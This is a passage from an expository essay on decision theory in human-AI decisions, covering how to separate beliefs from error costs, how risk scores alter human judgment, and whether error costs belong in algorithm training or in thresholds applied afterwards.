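An experimenter who controls the evidence can measure the value of L at which the doctor starts to act. This gives the value of the right-hand side, but only as a single number.

| | Believed share of patients who are ill | Prior odds | F/M | Acts when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who fears missed cases more | 20% | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
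| Doctor who thinks illness is more common | 33% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The doctors in the two rows make the same decision for every patient, although one considers a missed case eight times as bad as a false alarm and the other four times as bad. Telling doctors the true share of ill patients solves this problem only if they believe the figure and use it.

Inverse decision theory avoids this result by assuming that the researcher knows what the decision maker believes. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by asking decision makers for their beliefs. Rambachan can neither assume these beliefs are known nor ask about them, so he needs an exclusion restriction.

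### A score can change the weights

Showing participants a risk score raises a further difficulty, because the score may change how they weigh risk as well as what they believe about it. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions about bail or government loans.

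In the bail task, having the score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more averse to risk in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Both changes counteracted the benefits of more accurate predictions.

On the curve fitted to the radiologists' decisions, the bail result resembles an increase in β and the loan result resembles a shift in the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues assume that each radiologist has the same threshold for a condition whether or not the algorithm's prediction is on the screen. If the prediction affects radiologists as the score affected Green and Chen's participants, one estimate covers two different thresholds. A recommendation seemed to have this kind of effect in Kentucky, and Green and Chen's results suggest that a score without a recommendation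 can too. That would undermine any exclusion restriction under which a score changes only beliefs. But Green and Chen's participants were not judges or loan officers, and a score may have less effect on professionals with settled views about which mistakes are worse.

A change in someone's decisions also doesn't prove that they are now biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can support a claim of bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers provided. Participants need to know how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about the information they see to judge what it implies. The standard is the best decision given what participants could know at the time, so someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast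 hasn't made a mistake just because it stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one version of the experiment. In the other 29, participants may have guessed differently about what they were supposed to achieve.

This standard also raises the question of whether the radiologists could have avoided double counting. Before they started, they saw figures for the algorithm's overall accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. It is doubtful that even a perfect reasoner could have learned from these how much the algorithm's evidence overlapped with the radiologists' own. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of how the algorithm works. Feedback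 on past cases might correct a mistaken idea but would help less with bad reasoning.

Experimenters who want to study values can set a score for each mistake, which lets them judge who decided well. But participants who want the reward will then adopt the experimenter's error costs, as most of the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did. Without scores, participants can apply their own error costs, but researchers need to know their beliefs to interpret their choices.

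### Where the error costs should enter an algorithm

Suppose a hospital has decided how bad each mistake is and wants an algorithm that reflects this. It can penalise missed cases more heavily during training, or it can train the algorithm to predict probabilities as accurately as possible and apply the threshold afterwards.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two approaches on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They treated pneumonia cases as 99 times as important as others. They trained one version of the network with these weights, and trained a second version without them and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second version did better on the weighted standard at every stage of training and in every run, even though that standard should have favoured the first. They found the same pattern with a different kind of network that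 classifies everyday images.

Their explanation is that training rewards an algorithm for two things, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report for a patient whose true risk is q is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

| True risk | Best report under 99-to-1 weights |
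|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

A report above 50% means "treat", so the cutoff is correctly placed at a true risk of 1%. But patients with risks of 20% and 50% now get almost the same report. Training therefore gives the algorithm little reward for distinguishing them, and it may not learn image features that would also have helped with harder cases.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* turns this into a general argument. In its model, limits on data, computing power and network size restrict how much an algorithm can learn. If building error costs into training lowers the value of learning, the algorithm learns less, and its probabilities bunch closer to the average. No later adjustment can restore a distinction that the algorithm never learned. Training without error costs is then at least as good for every user, whatever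 their error costs.

The argument requires that building in error costs lowers the value of learning, which depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. The condition holds with weights of 1 for pneumonia and 1/99 for everything else. It fails with weights of 99 and 1, which have the same ratio, because the penalties for mistakes are then larger relative to the cost of learning, so learning is worth more in the weighted version. The theory therefore can't guarantee the X-ray result for every way of setting up the training. The experiment is good evidence for the networks tested, but a hospital with a different system would need to run its own comparison.

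The paper's main result assumes that users can turn a probability into the best decision without effort. The paper also describes how its advice can reverse when this does take effort. Suppose detailed probabilities would prevent 10 units of harm per 100 patients but take 12 units of effort to use. Doctors will ignore them and gain nothing. A cruder algorithm with the error costs built in might prevent only 6 units of harm but take 3 units of effort, for a net gain of 3.

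The paper cites an earlier version of Agarwal and colleagues' study as evidence that probabilities are hard to use. The radiologists in that study did use them badly, but the algorithm's predictions slowed them by only about 4%. Their main errors were underweighting and double counting, and it isn't clear that a cruder algorithm would have corrected either.

The reversal also depends on users having to either use the algorithm's output as given or ignore it. A hospital could instead train the algorithm to predict accurate probabilities and then simplify what doctors see, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did when they told loan specialists only whether a score was above 50%. This would save doctors effort without limiting what the algorithm learns.

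Error costs are also easier to change if they are applied after the algorithm predicts risk. Half of the radiologists' estimated thresholds for the main conditions were below 21% or above 56%, so an algorithm built around the median of 33% would suit few of them well. If a hospital later found that it had mistaken radiologists' wrong beliefs about risk for their error costs, it could quickly change a cutoff, but it would have to retrain an algorithm that had the mistake built in.
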